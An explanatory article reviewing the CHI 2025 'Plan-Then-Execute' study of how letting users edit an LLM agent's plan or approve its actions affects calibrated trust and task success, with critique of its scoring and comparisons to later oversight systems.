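# The "Plan-Then-Execute" study of user trust in LLM agents (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, CHI 2025)

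## The question, the agent and the experiment

*Plan-Then-Execute*, by Gaole He, Gianluca Demartini and Ujwal Gadiraju, is an experiment on how people supervise an AI assistant that acts on their behalf. The three presented it at CHI 2025, a conference on human-computer interaction in Yokohama. The 248 participants used the same assistant for six everyday tasks, such as setting an alarm or paying off a credit card. The assistant first wrote a plan and then carried it out, and the researchers varied whether the user could step in while it planned, while it acted, at both stages or at neither. They wanted to know whether stepping in makes people trust the assistant when it is right and distrust it when it is wrong, and whether it improves the results.

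The question is part of a longer line of work at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft), where Gadiraju studies when people should rely on an AI system and when they should overrule it. Gadiraju (2023), in *The How, What, and Why of Effective Human-AI Decision Making*, explained that this is hard because users have to judge each piece of advice separately, often without feedback on how well the system has been doing. Gaole He's doctoral thesis, *Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), which Gadiraju co-supervised, includes the experiment. According to its abstract, teams of a person and an AI system often do worse than the AI system alone, so adding a person would not necessarily help.

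Most earlier studies of this kind gave people a system that only advised them. An LLM agent, by contrast, is a program in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of text-generating system behind ChatGPT, chooses actions and carries them out through software tools, such as a flight-booking service. Such agents are now consumer products. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reported that OpenAI had opened its Dots agents to subscribers paying $20 a month. These agents browse the web, send email and make purchases for a user.

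Many agents decide on each action after seeing the result of the last one. He, Demartini and Gadiraju instead chose a plan-then-execute agent, which writes a complete step-by-step plan before it takes any action. A user who has seen the whole plan knows what is coming and can intervene at the right step. They also expected that separating planning from execution would make the task clearer and so less tiring to supervise. They argued that their findings should carry over to agents that mix planning and acting, because every agent does both. This argument is weaker than the others, because an agent that replans as it goes can recover from a bad plan, and theirs could not.

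### A person in the checker's place

The idea of having someone correct a model's draft comes from research on automated planning. In that field, a planning problem consists of a starting state, a goal and a set of actions, each with conditions for its use and effects on the state. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal. Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave such problems to language models and found that even the best of them, GPT-4, produced a working plan only about 12% of the time. The drafts still helped LPG, an automated planner that finds and repairs flaws in a plan. LPG needed fewer search steps when it started from these drafts than when it started from an empty or a random plan.

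In this arrangement, called LLM-Modulo, the model proposes an answer and a sound verifier checks it. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) develops it as a loop in which the model proposes a plan, a bank of critics tests it, and a controller turns the errors they find into the next prompt. With a plan-validating program as the critic, success on a block-stacking puzzle rose to 82% within 15 rounds. The guarantee comes entirely from the critics, because any plan that leaves the loop has passed them, however poor the model's earlier proposals were.

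He and colleagues proposed that people could be the sound planners, which only loosely follows the framework they borrowed from Kambhampati and colleagues. A validator checks every condition of every action every time, whereas a person may skim. Kambhampati and colleagues deliberately kept people out of the inner loop. They thought that checking draft after draft would take up too much of a person's time on complex problems, and they worried about the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its questioner. Similarly, someone who keeps prompting a model until the plan is right may have done the planning without noticing. In their framework, people help to describe the domain and clarify the request, and programs do the rest.

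The users in the Delft experiment changed the plan's text directly, so there was little risk of crediting the model with their work, but the objection about time and effort still applies. An earlier paper with the same main title as Valmeekam's, *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), was mildly encouraging, since people in it planned slightly more accurately with a model's help. He, Demartini and Gadiraju set out to test, more or less, whether an ordinary user can take the checker's place.

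### How the agent works

The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model that was already dated when the paper came out. The authors built the agent on a ready-made design from LangChain, a software library for LLM applications. LangChain's *Plan and execute* describes this design, in which a language model writes the plan and, usually, a separate agent with access to tools carries out the steps.

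Models have become far better at planning since then. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested several generations of models on 360 newly generated planning problems. GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, while the best conventional planner solved 234. These were formal puzzles, not tasks like setting an alarm or booking a flight, but a current agent would very likely draft better plans than some of the ones described below.

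The plans in the experiment have up to three levels, numbered 1, 1.1 and 1.1.1. A primary step is a top-level step and everything under it. In the alarm task, the user wants an alarm at 7:30 every weekday morning except Thursday, when it should ring at 8 in the evening. The plan's three primary steps are to set the weekday alarm, cancel Thursday's and set the new one. The first has sub-steps for specifying the time and days, setting the alarm and confirming that it worked. When execution begins, the agent turns this entire primary step into a single command, `create_alarm`, with the hour, minute and days as parameters, and then goes on to the next primary step.

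Each primary step becomes exactly one action. This is the most important rule for a user checking a plan, because if a primary step describes two actions, one of them may be left out. The authors call such a step a "grammar error", which is slightly misleading because the English is correct. They explained the format in a tutorial before the tasks began.

The tools were simulated. Each action called a function that the researchers had written in advance, so the agent moved no real money and booked no real flights.

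Where users could take part in planning, they saw the agent's draft on screen and could edit the text of any step, add a step at a number of their choice, or delete a step along with everything beneath it. They could also split a primary step in two, which directly fixed a step that contained two actions. Splitting at 2.2, for example, left 2.1 in place, created a new step 3 with a blank heading, moved the details of 2.2 under it as 3.1, and renumbered the rest of the plan. Another button opened a list of all the available actions and their parameters, so users could check whether each step matched an action the agent could take.

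Where users could take part in execution, they worked in a chat window. The agent posted one primary step and, on a blue card, the action it proposed to take. The user then had three possible responses:

- Proceed: the agent carries out the action and shows the result.
- Give feedback: the user types a comment, the agent proposes an action again, and the user chooses again.
- Specify the action: the user picks an action from the list and fills in the parameters by hand, and the agent runs it directly.

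After seeing the result, users could still send feedback and have the agent retry the step, or move on to the next one. They could not return to the plan or insert an action for which it had no step, so they could not fix an error in the plan's structure once execution had started.

### Four groups, six tasks

He and colleagues used a 2 × 2 design to vary whether participants could take part in planning and in execution. In the fully automatic group (63 people, AP-AE in the paper), the agent carried out the plan as written, without user involvement. The execution-only group (64, AP-UE) could not change the plan but could approve, correct or replace each action. The planning-only group (61, UP-AE) could edit the plan but then had to let the agent run. The both-stages group (60, UP-UE) could edit the plan and also approve, correct or replace each action. All four groups answered the same questions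 about trust.

The researchers recruited 347 people through Prolific, a paid-study website, and kept 248. They had calculated that they needed 244 for an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Participants were between 18 and 50 years old (32.5 on average), were proficient in English, and had at least 40 successful submissions on Prolific and an approval rate above 90%. They earned £8.10 an hour for an estimated half hour, and the both-stages group was paid for ten more minutes. Participants also earned a bonus of 5 pence for each high-quality plan and each correct result. The most they could earn in bonuses over the six tasks was 60 pence, which is small compared with the hypothetical $12,000 moved in one of the tasks.

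Most of the participants excluded from the analysis had failed an attention check. Four others were excluded because they had produced more than three low-quality plans in six tasks. Only one of the six starting plans counted as low-quality, so this rule could exclude only people who were able to edit the plans. Removing some of the worst editors must have made user-involved planning look better, but only slightly, since there were just four of them.

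The tasks come from UltraTool, a benchmark for tool-using language models presented in *Planning, Creation, Usage* (Huang, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). Experts in more than 20 domains wrote the original requests to reflect real needs. GPT-4 produced further variants of the requests and drafted the reference plans, which human experts then refined. He, Demartini and Gadiraju selected ten tasks with more than ten steps (including sub-steps) and at least three actions. In a pilot study, nine participants rated how risky it felt to rely on the assistant for each task. The researchers labelled the five tasks with the highest ratings "high risk" and the other five "low risk", then kept three of each.

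Complexity here means the number of different actions plus the number of named items that a user has to keep in mind. The alarm task scores 5 and the trip to Japan scores 14. Every task labelled "complex" scores more than 9.

| Task | What the user asks for | Risk | Complexity | Starting plan quality (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Currency | Buy 10,000 euros with dollars, then sell 5,000 dollars for euros | High | Simple | 2 |
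| 2. Credit card | Look up the debt, repay $12,000 from savings, check the bills for the next 30 days | High | Complex | 3 |
| 3. TV repair | Book a screen repair for 6 PM tomorrow and report the reservation number | High | Complex | 3 |
| 4. Alarm | Set a weekday alarm, then change Thursday's to the evening | Low | Simple | 5 |
| 5. Flights | Fly from London to Amsterdam tomorrow morning and back tomorrow night | Low | Simple | 5 |
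| 6. Japan trip | Plan a week with seven sights, with hotels at no more than 10,000 yen a night | Low | Complex | 5 |

Every high-risk task started from a faulty plan and every low-risk task from a correct one, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of high stakes from the effect of a bad plan. The risk labels may not be independent of the plans either, since the pilot participants were rating their reliance on this particular assistant and may have rated it lower where its plan looked wrong. "Low risk" is also relative, since booking two flights still has consequences. When interpreting the results, it is safer to go by the table's last column.

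### Hypotheses and measures

The authors expected involvement to help at both stages. Editing a plan resembles debugging a program, they reasoned, and should put people in a critical frame of mind, while checking each action gives them more chances to catch a mistake. Participants met the six tasks in random order, and the authors tested four hypotheses:

- H1: user-involved planning leads to better-calibrated trust in the plan than automatic planning does.
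- H2: user-involved planning leads to better task performance than automatic planning does.
- H3: user-involved execution leads to better-calibrated trust in the result than automatic execution does.
- H4: user-involved execution leads to better task performance than automatic execution does.

When testing H3 and H4, the researchers excluded cases where a participant's edits had made the plan worse, so that errors from the planning stage would not make user involvement in execution look less effective.

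Researchers commonly call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. Testing four hypotheses raises the odds of a false positive, so He and colleagues divided 0.05 by four (a Bonferroni correction) and set the threshold at 0.0125. But they also tested each hypothesis on individual tasks and used more than one measure of performance. They therefore ran many more than four tests, so a significant result on only one task deserves some caution.

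*Plan quality*, one of three performance measures, is the authors' rating of a plan, edited or not, from 1 to 5. A plan that fails to cover the task's requirements gets a 1, and one that covers them but contains a grammar error gets a 2. A plan gets a 3 if at least one step calls for a different action from the one in the reference solution, and a 4 if a detail that an action needs, such as a date or an account number, is missing or wrong. A plan that covers every requirement and includes every necessary detail gets a 5.

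*Action sequence accuracy* (ACCₛ) is the share of tasks in which the agent's actions exactly match the reference sequence. *Execution accuracy* (ACCₑ) is the share with a correct result, even if the agent took harmless extra steps. If an agent searches for flights twice and then books the right one, the task counts towards ACCₑ but not ACCₛ.

The central measure is *calibrated trust*, which means trusting what is right and distrusting what is wrong. For each task, participants answered yes or no to whether they trusted the plan to lead to a correct outcome, and did the same for the execution. The scores are:

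CTₚ = I(trust = yes, plan quality = 5) + I(trust = no, plan quality < 5)

CTₑ = I(trust = yes, ACCₑ = 1) + I(trust = no, ACCₑ = 0)

I(…) equals 1 if both conditions in the brackets hold and 0 otherwise. A participant scores 1 on the plan for trusting a perfect plan or distrusting an imperfect one, and 0 otherwise. The same rule applies to the result, with "correct" and "wrong" in place of "perfect" and "imperfect". For example, someone who trusts the original alarm plan scores 1, and someone who trusts the original TV repair plan, which is rated 3, scores 0. The average score across participants is the share of correct judgements. Under CTₚ, a plan rated 4 counts as untrustworthy, just as a plan rated 1 does.

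He, Demartini and Gadiraju also measured trust in the ordinary sense, with a standard questionnaire at the end of the session. Participants rated, from 1 to 5, the system's reliability and competence, how understandable and predictable it was, its developers' intentions, and their trust in automation. The questionnaire's other two scales, familiarity with such systems and general propensity to trust, served as background variables, as did participants' own estimates of their experience with LLMs and with automatic assistants. During each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how risky it seemed and how confident they were about the plan and about the execution.

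The researchers used NASA-TLX, a workload questionnaire, to measure how demanding the checking was for participants. It has six scales from −7 to 7: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. Participants could also comment in their own words on the planning, the execution and the study as a whole.

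## Three tasks with faulty plans

The agent's starting plans for the currency exchange, the credit card payment and the TV repair were all faulty. According to the study's appendix, the currency plan needed a step split in two, the card plan needed an extra step, and the repair plan had one step too many. The table shows the results He and colleagues reported for each group. "Exact match" stands for action sequence accuracy (ACCₛ) and "correct result" for execution accuracy (ACCₑ).

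| Task | Measure | Fully automatic | Execution-only | Planning-only | Both-stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency | Plan quality (1–5) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| | Exact match | 0% | 0% | 10% | 12% |
| | Correct result | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Credit card | Plan quality (1–5) | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| | Exact match | 78% | 64% | 61% | 57% |
| | Correct result | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| TV repair | Plan quality (1–5) | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
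| | Exact match | 44% | 12% | 36% | 28% |
| | Correct result | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |

### Currency exchange

The user asks for two trades, a purchase of 10,000 euros and a sale of 5,000 dollars, and the agent's plan put both into one primary step. The repair is to press "split step" at 2.2:

| Original plan | Plan after the split |
|---|---|
| 1. Log in | 1. Log in |
| 2. Conduct the transactions | 2. Conduct the transactions |
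| 2.1 Buy euros | 2.1 Buy euros |
| 2.2 Sell dollars | 3. (blank heading for the user to fill in) |
| | 3.1 Sell dollars |

The agent takes one action per primary step, so it made only two calls when working from the original plan. It called `bank_account_login` for step 1 and `buy_currency`, with 10,000 as the amount, for step 2. It then had no steps left, so it never sold the dollars. After the split, the sale has its own primary step, and the agent can carry out both trades.

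Nobody in the two groups that could not edit the plan got a correct result. In the two groups that could, 10% and 13% did, or about 14 of 121 people. The improvement is statistically significant, but nearly nine in ten people who could edit the plan still failed, even though a tutorial had explained the one-action rule.

The fault is hard to see because nothing is missing from the plan's text, which lists the purchase with three smaller steps under it and the sale with five. Only the numbering is wrong, and a reader is unlikely to notice that without remembering how the agent uses it. Both trades also convert dollars into euros, which may have made it easier to overlook that one of them had not happened.

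Users in the execution-only group could not fix this by approving actions one by one. They saw the login and then the purchase, both of which were correct, but the sale never came up for approval. If they had rejected the purchase and specified the sale instead, the purchase would have been missing.

The only possible workaround was to let the purchase go through, then have the agent retry the step and ask it for the sale. None of the 64 people in the execution-only group got a correct result that way. He, Demartini and Gadiraju did not regard it as a real option, writing that users who noticed the missing action had no chance to add a step for it.

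Structural faults like this one were far more damaging than other faults. Across the experiment, plans rated 1 or 2 led to a correct result 1.8% of the time, compared with 59% for plans rated 3 or 4.

### Credit card payment

In this task, the user identifies the credit card only by its last five digits, 12345. The plan has one primary step each for looking up the debt, repaying it and checking upcoming bills. The agent turned these steps into calls to `check_balance`, `pay_credit_card` and `check_credit_card_bills`, and used "12345" as the card number in all three.

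According to the appendix, the plan lacks a primary step that searches for the card and finds its full number, 4980981092312345. He and colleagues wrote that the agent cannot carry out the task correctly without that number. Yet they scored 78% of the fully automatic runs as correct, even though nobody in that group could have added the missing step.

The exact-match score was also 78%. A plan with three primary steps can produce at most three actions, so those runs could match the reference sequence only if it also lacked the lookup. The researchers therefore seem to have rated the plan against a solution with the lookup and scored the runs against one without it.

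The simulated tools may have hidden the problem. Huang and colleagues acknowledged that UltraTool's tools are only descriptions and cannot run. The Delft team's working versions may have accepted a five-digit card number, which a real bank would probably reject.

Neither the paper nor the description of its published dataset explains the mismatch. The dataset, *User Interaction Dataset for CHI 2025 paper "Plan-Then-Execute"* (2025), includes the study's code and data, so checking the reference sequence used for scoring should resolve the mismatch.

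Until someone settles whether the scoring is right, the 78% is weak evidence that the agent can do this task alone. If the scoring is right, the plan was barely faulty, and the study penalised people for trusting a plan that usually worked.

The comparison between groups is a little more reliable, since the same scoring presumably applied to everyone. It shows no benefit from users intervening. The fully automatic group did best and the planning-only group did worst, at 66%, but none of the differences were significant. Users' edits did not improve the plan on average either.

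### TV repair

The repair plan has four primary steps: get the user's contact details, find a repair service, book the repair, and send the user the reservation number. The agent had no tool for sending the number. In the run printed in the appendix, it called `appliance_repair_request` again at the fourth step with the same details, which made a duplicate booking.

The intended fix is to delete the fourth step or override the unnecessary action when it comes up. But the user had asked for the reservation number, so step 4 looks necessary to anyone checking the plan against the request. Only someone who compared the step with the list of available actions would find that no action matched it and that the booking step already included getting the number. On average, people who could edit this plan made it slightly but significantly worse.

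This task also shows how far the two accuracy measures can diverge. In the execution-only group, 12% of runs matched the reference sequence exactly, but 42% ended with a correct result. In the both-stages group, the figures were 28% and 52%. The two measures were identical in the two groups where the agent ran alone.

The gap therefore appeared only where people could intervene during execution. He and colleagues explained that execution accuracy is not lowered by failed attempts to produce an action or by harmless extra actions. Users who corrected the agent often caused both. Over the six tasks, they sent feedback 163 times after an action had run, and a retry can easily add an action to the sequence.

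The conclusion depends on the measure. The researchers tested H4, the hypothesis that stepping in during execution improves performance, and found that automatic execution was significantly better on exact matches. On correct results, the groups did not differ significantly, and the both-stages group scored highest. Correct results are the better guide to whether the user got what they wanted, though this measure depends on the researchers' judgement of what is harmless. They do not seem to have counted a second booking as harmless. If they had, the automatic runs would have scored higher on correct results than on exact matches.

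### How people edited the plans

Of the 121 participants who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, and 90 used the buttons for adding, deleting or splitting steps. Over the six tasks they made 394 deletions, 183 additions and 126 splits.

Only the currency plan needed a split, so 126 splits would have been enough for everyone to repair it once. Since only about 14 people completed both trades, many of the splits must have been in the wrong place or in the wrong plan. He and colleagues did not break the counts down by task. The deletions are also hard to explain as repairs, because removing the superfluous step from the TV plan took one click and people averaged more than three deletions each. Some edits damaged plans that had been correct.

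In their comments, participants asked for a way to drag steps into a new order and for an undo button, which would have been useful because deleting a step also removed everything beneath it. One person found the plans "far, far too detailed". Another found planning very difficult and wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)", although a couple had clearly needed another look. This participant wanted to test a plan, see what happened and then revise it.

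He and colleagues took up that idea, suggesting that the agent could first simulate the whole task so that the user could see the outcome before deciding whether to step in. They also proposed showing the predicted action beside each step while the user edits the plan.

They did not test this second proposal, but it suits two of the three faults well. The user would have seen a purchase and no sale beside step 2 of the currency plan, and might have seen the second booking beside step 4 of the TV plan. It would have helped less with the card payment, where the user would have had to realise that "12345" was not a complete card number. The agent's predictions also varied between runs, so a preview could be misleading unless the agent carried out the same action it had shown.

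### Planning together in later systems

Two later systems let people go back to the plan after work has started. One is *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), an open-source research prototype from Microsoft that browses the web, runs code and handles files. It shows its plan as a list of plain-language steps. The user can edit the steps directly or ask for changes in a chat, and must accept the plan before the agent begins.

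A step in Magentic-UI can include several actions. During execution, each step's banner contains all the actions the agent takes for it, so a step like "conduct the transactions" could cover both a purchase and a sale. The user can pause at any time, change the remaining steps, or take over the browser. The agent also asks for approval before high-stakes actions.

Mozannar and colleagues tested the system on four benchmarks of web and general-assistant tasks: WebVoyager, GAIA, AssistantBench and WebGames. They also tested it with simulated users on GAIA, ran safety tests and studied how real people used it. They concluded that it had the potential to make working with agents safer and more efficient. Their studies with real people were qualitative, so there is no success rate to compare with the 10% and 13% in the currency task.

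*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (Zeyu He, not Gaole He, with Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents AMBIPOM, a prototype that draws the plan as a graph. Each card is a subtask, and the links show which subtasks need the results of others. A card lists its inputs, its outputs and the agent that will do the work. The four agents specialise in code, mathematics, search and common sense. Users can edit the graph before and during execution, run a single card, and split or merge cards by hand or with a language model's help. They can also ask in words for a new version of the whole plan or a selected part.

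He, Kim and colleagues tested AMBIPOM with 13 volunteers from an industry research lab, all of whom used language models at least daily. Each volunteer revised the plans for eight multi-step questions, four with AMBIPOM and four with a simpler version that offered only basic edits and whole-plan feedback. People's plans were slightly better with the simpler version, which the researchers had not expected, but the splitting and merging tools made the work less mentally demanding. Ten of the 13 preferred to clean up the plan before running anything, while the other three ran it early and used the failures to guide their edits.

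In a separate test, the researchers damaged 200 correct plans in various ways to make 1,150 broken ones, and gave a language model instructions for repairing each. When the instruction was to split a step and the model rewrote the whole plan, it restored the original structure every time. On a set of mathematics problems where the repair was to add a missing step, plans that the model rewrote in full gave the right answer 86% of the time, compared with 27% when the model instead produced a list of edits to apply one by one.

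These results suggest that users may no longer need to operate a split button and could describe the change they want instead. But every instruction in the test already identified the fault, which most people in the currency task seem to have failed to do.

Both systems let users return to the plan, but they only partly solve the other problem, that users could not tell which action a step would become. Magentic-UI shows actions as they happen, with a brief animated preview of what the agent is about to do in the browser. AMBIPOM's cards show who will do a step and with what inputs, but the search queries, code and calculations appear only after the step has run. The Delft team proposed showing the predicted action beside each step in advance, which neither system does. AMBIPOM users can run a single card to find out what it does, which is fine for a web search but not for a currency purchase.

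## Three tasks with correct plans, and the success rate over all six

"Plan-Then-Execute" rates the agent's starting plans for the alarm, the flights and the Japan trip 5 out of 5, so users could not improve these plans by editing them and might make them worse. Checking the agent's actions could still help, because the agent sometimes made mistakes while following a good plan.

| Task | Measure | Fully automatic | Execution-only | Planning-only | Both-stages |
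|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Plan quality (1–5) | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.3 | 4.8 |
| | Correct result | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Flights | Plan quality (1–5) | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| | Correct result | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Japan trip | Plan quality (1–5) | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 4.6 |
| | Correct result | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |

### The alarm

The alarm task was the only one of the six in which people who could edit the plan got a correct result significantly less often than people who could not.

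In the planning-only group, 46 of 61 people got a correct result. When He and colleagues left out the runs in which edits had lowered the plan's rating, the group's success rate rose to 94%, almost exactly what the agent achieved alone. To reach that rate, they must have left out at least 12 runs. So about one in five people, or more, spoiled a correct plan by editing it.

He and colleagues did not describe these edits, but two features of the plan may have prompted them. The first step is headed "Set the alarm for every day", although the details beneath it correctly specify Monday to Friday. The plan also sets a Thursday morning alarm and then cancels it. A user might have simplified this by setting the alarm for only the other four mornings and deleting the cancellation. The alarms would then ring at the right times, but the actions would no longer match the reference solution, so some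 of the apparent harm may come from the scoring.

### The flights

In the flight-booking task, the agent searched for a morning flight and booked it, then did the same for the evening return. It failed for only one of the 63 people in the fully automatic group, which left almost no room for improvement. The other three groups did slightly worse, but not significantly. Edits again lowered the plan's average rating. When the runs that edits had made worse are excluded, the two editing groups succeeded 100% and 98% of the time.

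The request itself may have misled some users. It mentions an important meeting next Wednesday but asks for flights out and back tomorrow, and a user who assumed the date was a mistake and changed it would have failed the task.

He, Demartini and Gadiraju conceded that full control may not be worth having for simple jobs like setting an alarm. People will not want an assistant if supervising it takes more effort than doing the job themselves.

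### The Japan trip

The plan for the Japan trip had three primary steps: draw up possible itineraries, select one, and book hotels. The agent passed the dates and the seven sights to an itinerary planner without trouble. It then called `select_itinerary` with "route-1" instead of the correct "route-2", and carried the mistake into the hotel booking.

Nobody could have caught this by reading the plan. Step 2 included asking the user to choose a route, but when the agent ran alone, it chose one itself. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, says more generally that a person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong value that the agent later passes to a tool.

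People do rely on plans in this way. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they supervise coding agents. The developers put a lot of work into plans beforehand and rarely watched the agent while it worked. Afterwards, several treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done, which would have misled them on the Japan trip. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as did the interviewers, and most gave their agents fairly small tasks, so the habit may be less common elsewhere.

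Users who took part in execution had a better chance of getting the right trip, because they saw "route-1" before the agent acted on it and could correct it. About 28 of the 124 people in the two groups that checked actions got a correct result, compared with about 6 of the 124 in the two groups that did not. This was the only task in which checking actions significantly raised the success rate. Still, just over three in four of the people who could have corrected the agent did not end up with the right trip.

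To judge the route number, the user had to go back to the proposed itineraries and compare them with a request that named seven sights, fixed one of them to 4 October and gave exact departure and return times. He and colleagues wrote that the agent's choice conflicted with the request but did not say how, so it is hard to tell how easy the mistake was to notice.

People also miss hidden mistakes in programming. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a controlled study with 36 participants, a coding agent sometimes produced work with silent defects. Participants often missed them because they ran only generic checks, did not gather evidence that would have exposed the defects, or misread the evidence they had.

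In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested a possible remedy, an interface that spelled out what the task required and what the agent had assumed. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

### How often people stepped in, and why good plans failed

Of the 124 participants in the Delft experiment who could take part in execution, 114 tried to change at least one action and 105 specified at least one by hand. Altogether they specified 445 actions and sent feedback 91 times before an action ran and 163 times afterwards. The six original plans contain 19 primary steps, so these participants had roughly 2,350 actions to check and replaced the equivalent of nearly one in five by hand.

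Many of those replacements were probably necessary. In the study, 235 of 717 runs that had a plan rated 5 failed. In 48.9% of the failures, the agent chose the right action but gave it a wrong parameter, such as the wrong route. In 48.5% it could not produce a valid action at some step, and in the remaining 2.6% it chose the wrong action.

"Plan-Then-Execute" reports a success rate of 66.7% with a perfect plan, not much above the 59% for plans rated 3 or 4. The gap is small mostly because the Japan trip often failed even with a perfect plan. In the two groups that could not edit, about 125 runs with perfect plans failed, and 108 of those were Japan trips. The same groups succeeded 93% of the time on the alarm and flight tasks.

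These numbers also suggest that the Japan trip had problems besides the wrong route. Wrong parameters of every kind account for only about half of the failures with perfect plans, while the Japan trip accounts for far more than half, so in many of its failed runs the agent must have got stuck on a step for which it could not produce a valid action. A user would notice that more easily than a plausible but wrong route, but would still have to fill in the right action.

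### The average over all six tasks

The agent running alone reached a correct result 54% of the time across all six tasks, including the three with faulty plans. The next table shows how many percentage points above or below this rate each of the other groups was.

| Task | Fully automatic | Execution-only | Planning-only | Both-stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency | 0% | 0 | +10 | +13 |
| Credit card | 78% | −6 | −12 | −3 |
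| TV repair | 44% | −2 | −8 | +8 |
| Alarm | 95% | −6 | −20 | −13 |
| Flights | 98% | −7 | −6 | −8 |
| Japan trip | 6% | +17 | −3 | +16 |
| **Average** | **54%** | **−1** | **−7** | **+2** |

The averages are therefore 54%, 53%, 47% and 56%, and they do not differ significantly. He and colleagues concluded that the results supported neither hypothesis about performance. H2 was that editing plans would help. Editing helped with the currency exchange but hurt with the alarm, and it significantly lowered average plan quality. H4 was that checking actions would help, but checking significantly improved the rate of correct results only for the Japan trip.

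In the execution-only column, a real benefit on one task disappears in the average. The group gained 17 points on the Japan trip but lost 21 points in total on the credit card, the TV repair, the alarm and the flights. None of those four losses is significant, so they may be due to chance. They may also result from users intervening, since a person who fills in parameters by hand can replace a correct action with a wrong one.

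In their discussion, He and colleagues wrote that involvement in execution "brings more consistent benefits" than involvement in planning. One way to test this is to compare, within each task, groups that differ only in whether people could check actions. Success was higher with checking in six of these 12 comparisons, lower in five and equal in one. When groups are compared in the same way for plan editing, success was higher with editing in four comparisons and lower in eight.

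So checking actions did less harm than editing plans, but "consistent" overstates its benefit. Five of the six gains came in the groups that could also edit. Among people who had to use the agent's own plan, checking helped only with the Japan trip. One of the five gains, the both-stages group's lead over the planning-only group on the alarm, is doubtful because its alarm plans were already better (4.8 against 4.3) before anyone had checked an action.

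### The runs and people left out

When He and colleagues tested the effect of checking actions, they dropped the runs in which editing had made the plan worse. Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start, but dropping runs because of what people did later undoes some of that.

Only the two editing groups could lose runs this way, which raised their averages to 50% and 58%. The other two groups kept all their runs, including those of people who would have ruined the plan if they could have edited it. Comparing the both-stages group's 58% with the agent's 54% therefore makes human involvement look better than it was. The filtering also affected the two editing groups unequally. The planning-only group lost at least 12 of its 61 alarm runs, while the both-stages group may have lost as few as four of its 60.

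The exclusion of four people for writing too many low-quality plans raises a similar problem. He and colleagues did not report which of the two editing groups these four were in. Including them would have only a small effect, but the both-stages group leads the agent by only two points. If all four were in that group and failed every task, including them would lower its average to about 53% and eliminate the lead.

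### Advice based on the experiment

*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025), a guide to building secure plan-then-execute agents, recommends automatic planning with user-involved execution for many critical systems. It cites He and colleagues for the claim that people are good at catching specific errors during execution, particularly on complex or risky tasks.

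The researchers recommend the arrangement used in the execution-only group, which succeeded 53% of the time, against 54% for the agent alone. The group clearly beat the agent only on the Japan trip, a complex task that the researchers had labelled low-risk. It did no better than the agent on the three high-risk tasks. The experiment gives some reason not to let ordinary users rewrite plans, but it does not show that having users approve actions makes an agent more reliable overall.

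For the highest stakes, Del Rosario and colleagues instead advise having an expert approve the whole plan before the agent acts, because a convincing but wrong plan leads to a wrong result even if someone supervises every step. The currency exchange task supports this reasoning. But the Delft participants were not experts, and they edited plans rather than accepting or rejecting them, so the experiment did not test this advice either.

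The guide's advice also has security reasons that do not depend on these averages. An agent that fixes its plan before reading any web pages or emails is harder for an attacker to divert with instructions hidden in them. A required approval can also stop an irreversible payment, even if most approvals achieve nothing.

### Later evidence on checking actions

In the Delft experiment, people in the execution groups had to respond to every action. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, asked how often people should have to respond. They first watched eight people supervise commercial agents. These people repeatedly confirmed the result, found the first error, corrected it, and waited while the agent redid everything after it.

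They turned this routine into a model that chooses when to ask for confirmation. Suppose each step *k* has a probability *p*ₖ of being right, and the user has confirmed everything up to step *i*. The probability that the first error comes at step *m* is then

*p*ᵢ₊₁ × … × *p*ₘ₋₁ × (1 − *p*ₘ)

For each possible checkpoint, the model adds the time needed to confirm the work so far to the expected time needed to find and correct an error and redo the work. It works backwards from the end of the task to find the set of checkpoints with the lowest total time. In a five-step example with two unreliable early steps, it places checks after steps 2 and 3, then lets the last two steps run together. The chance of an error rises quickly with the number of steps. At 87.5% accuracy per step, which the researchers assumed for online shopping, eight steps all succeed only about a third of the time.

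Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people supervise a simulated agent that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game, with errors planted in most runs. People finished in 229 seconds on average with the model's checkpoints, compared with 265 seconds when they checked only at the end, a reduction of 13.54%. The checkpoints reduced the time by about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but made people 4.5% slower when it came late. Thirty-nine participants (81%) preferred the intermediate checks.

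This is good evidence that a few well-placed checks are better than one at the end, at least for saving time. The choice of route in the Japan trip would be a natural place for a check, because the hotel booking depends on it. But in the model, a user who looks at a wrong result will recognise it as wrong, and most people on the Japan trip failed to correct the mistake.

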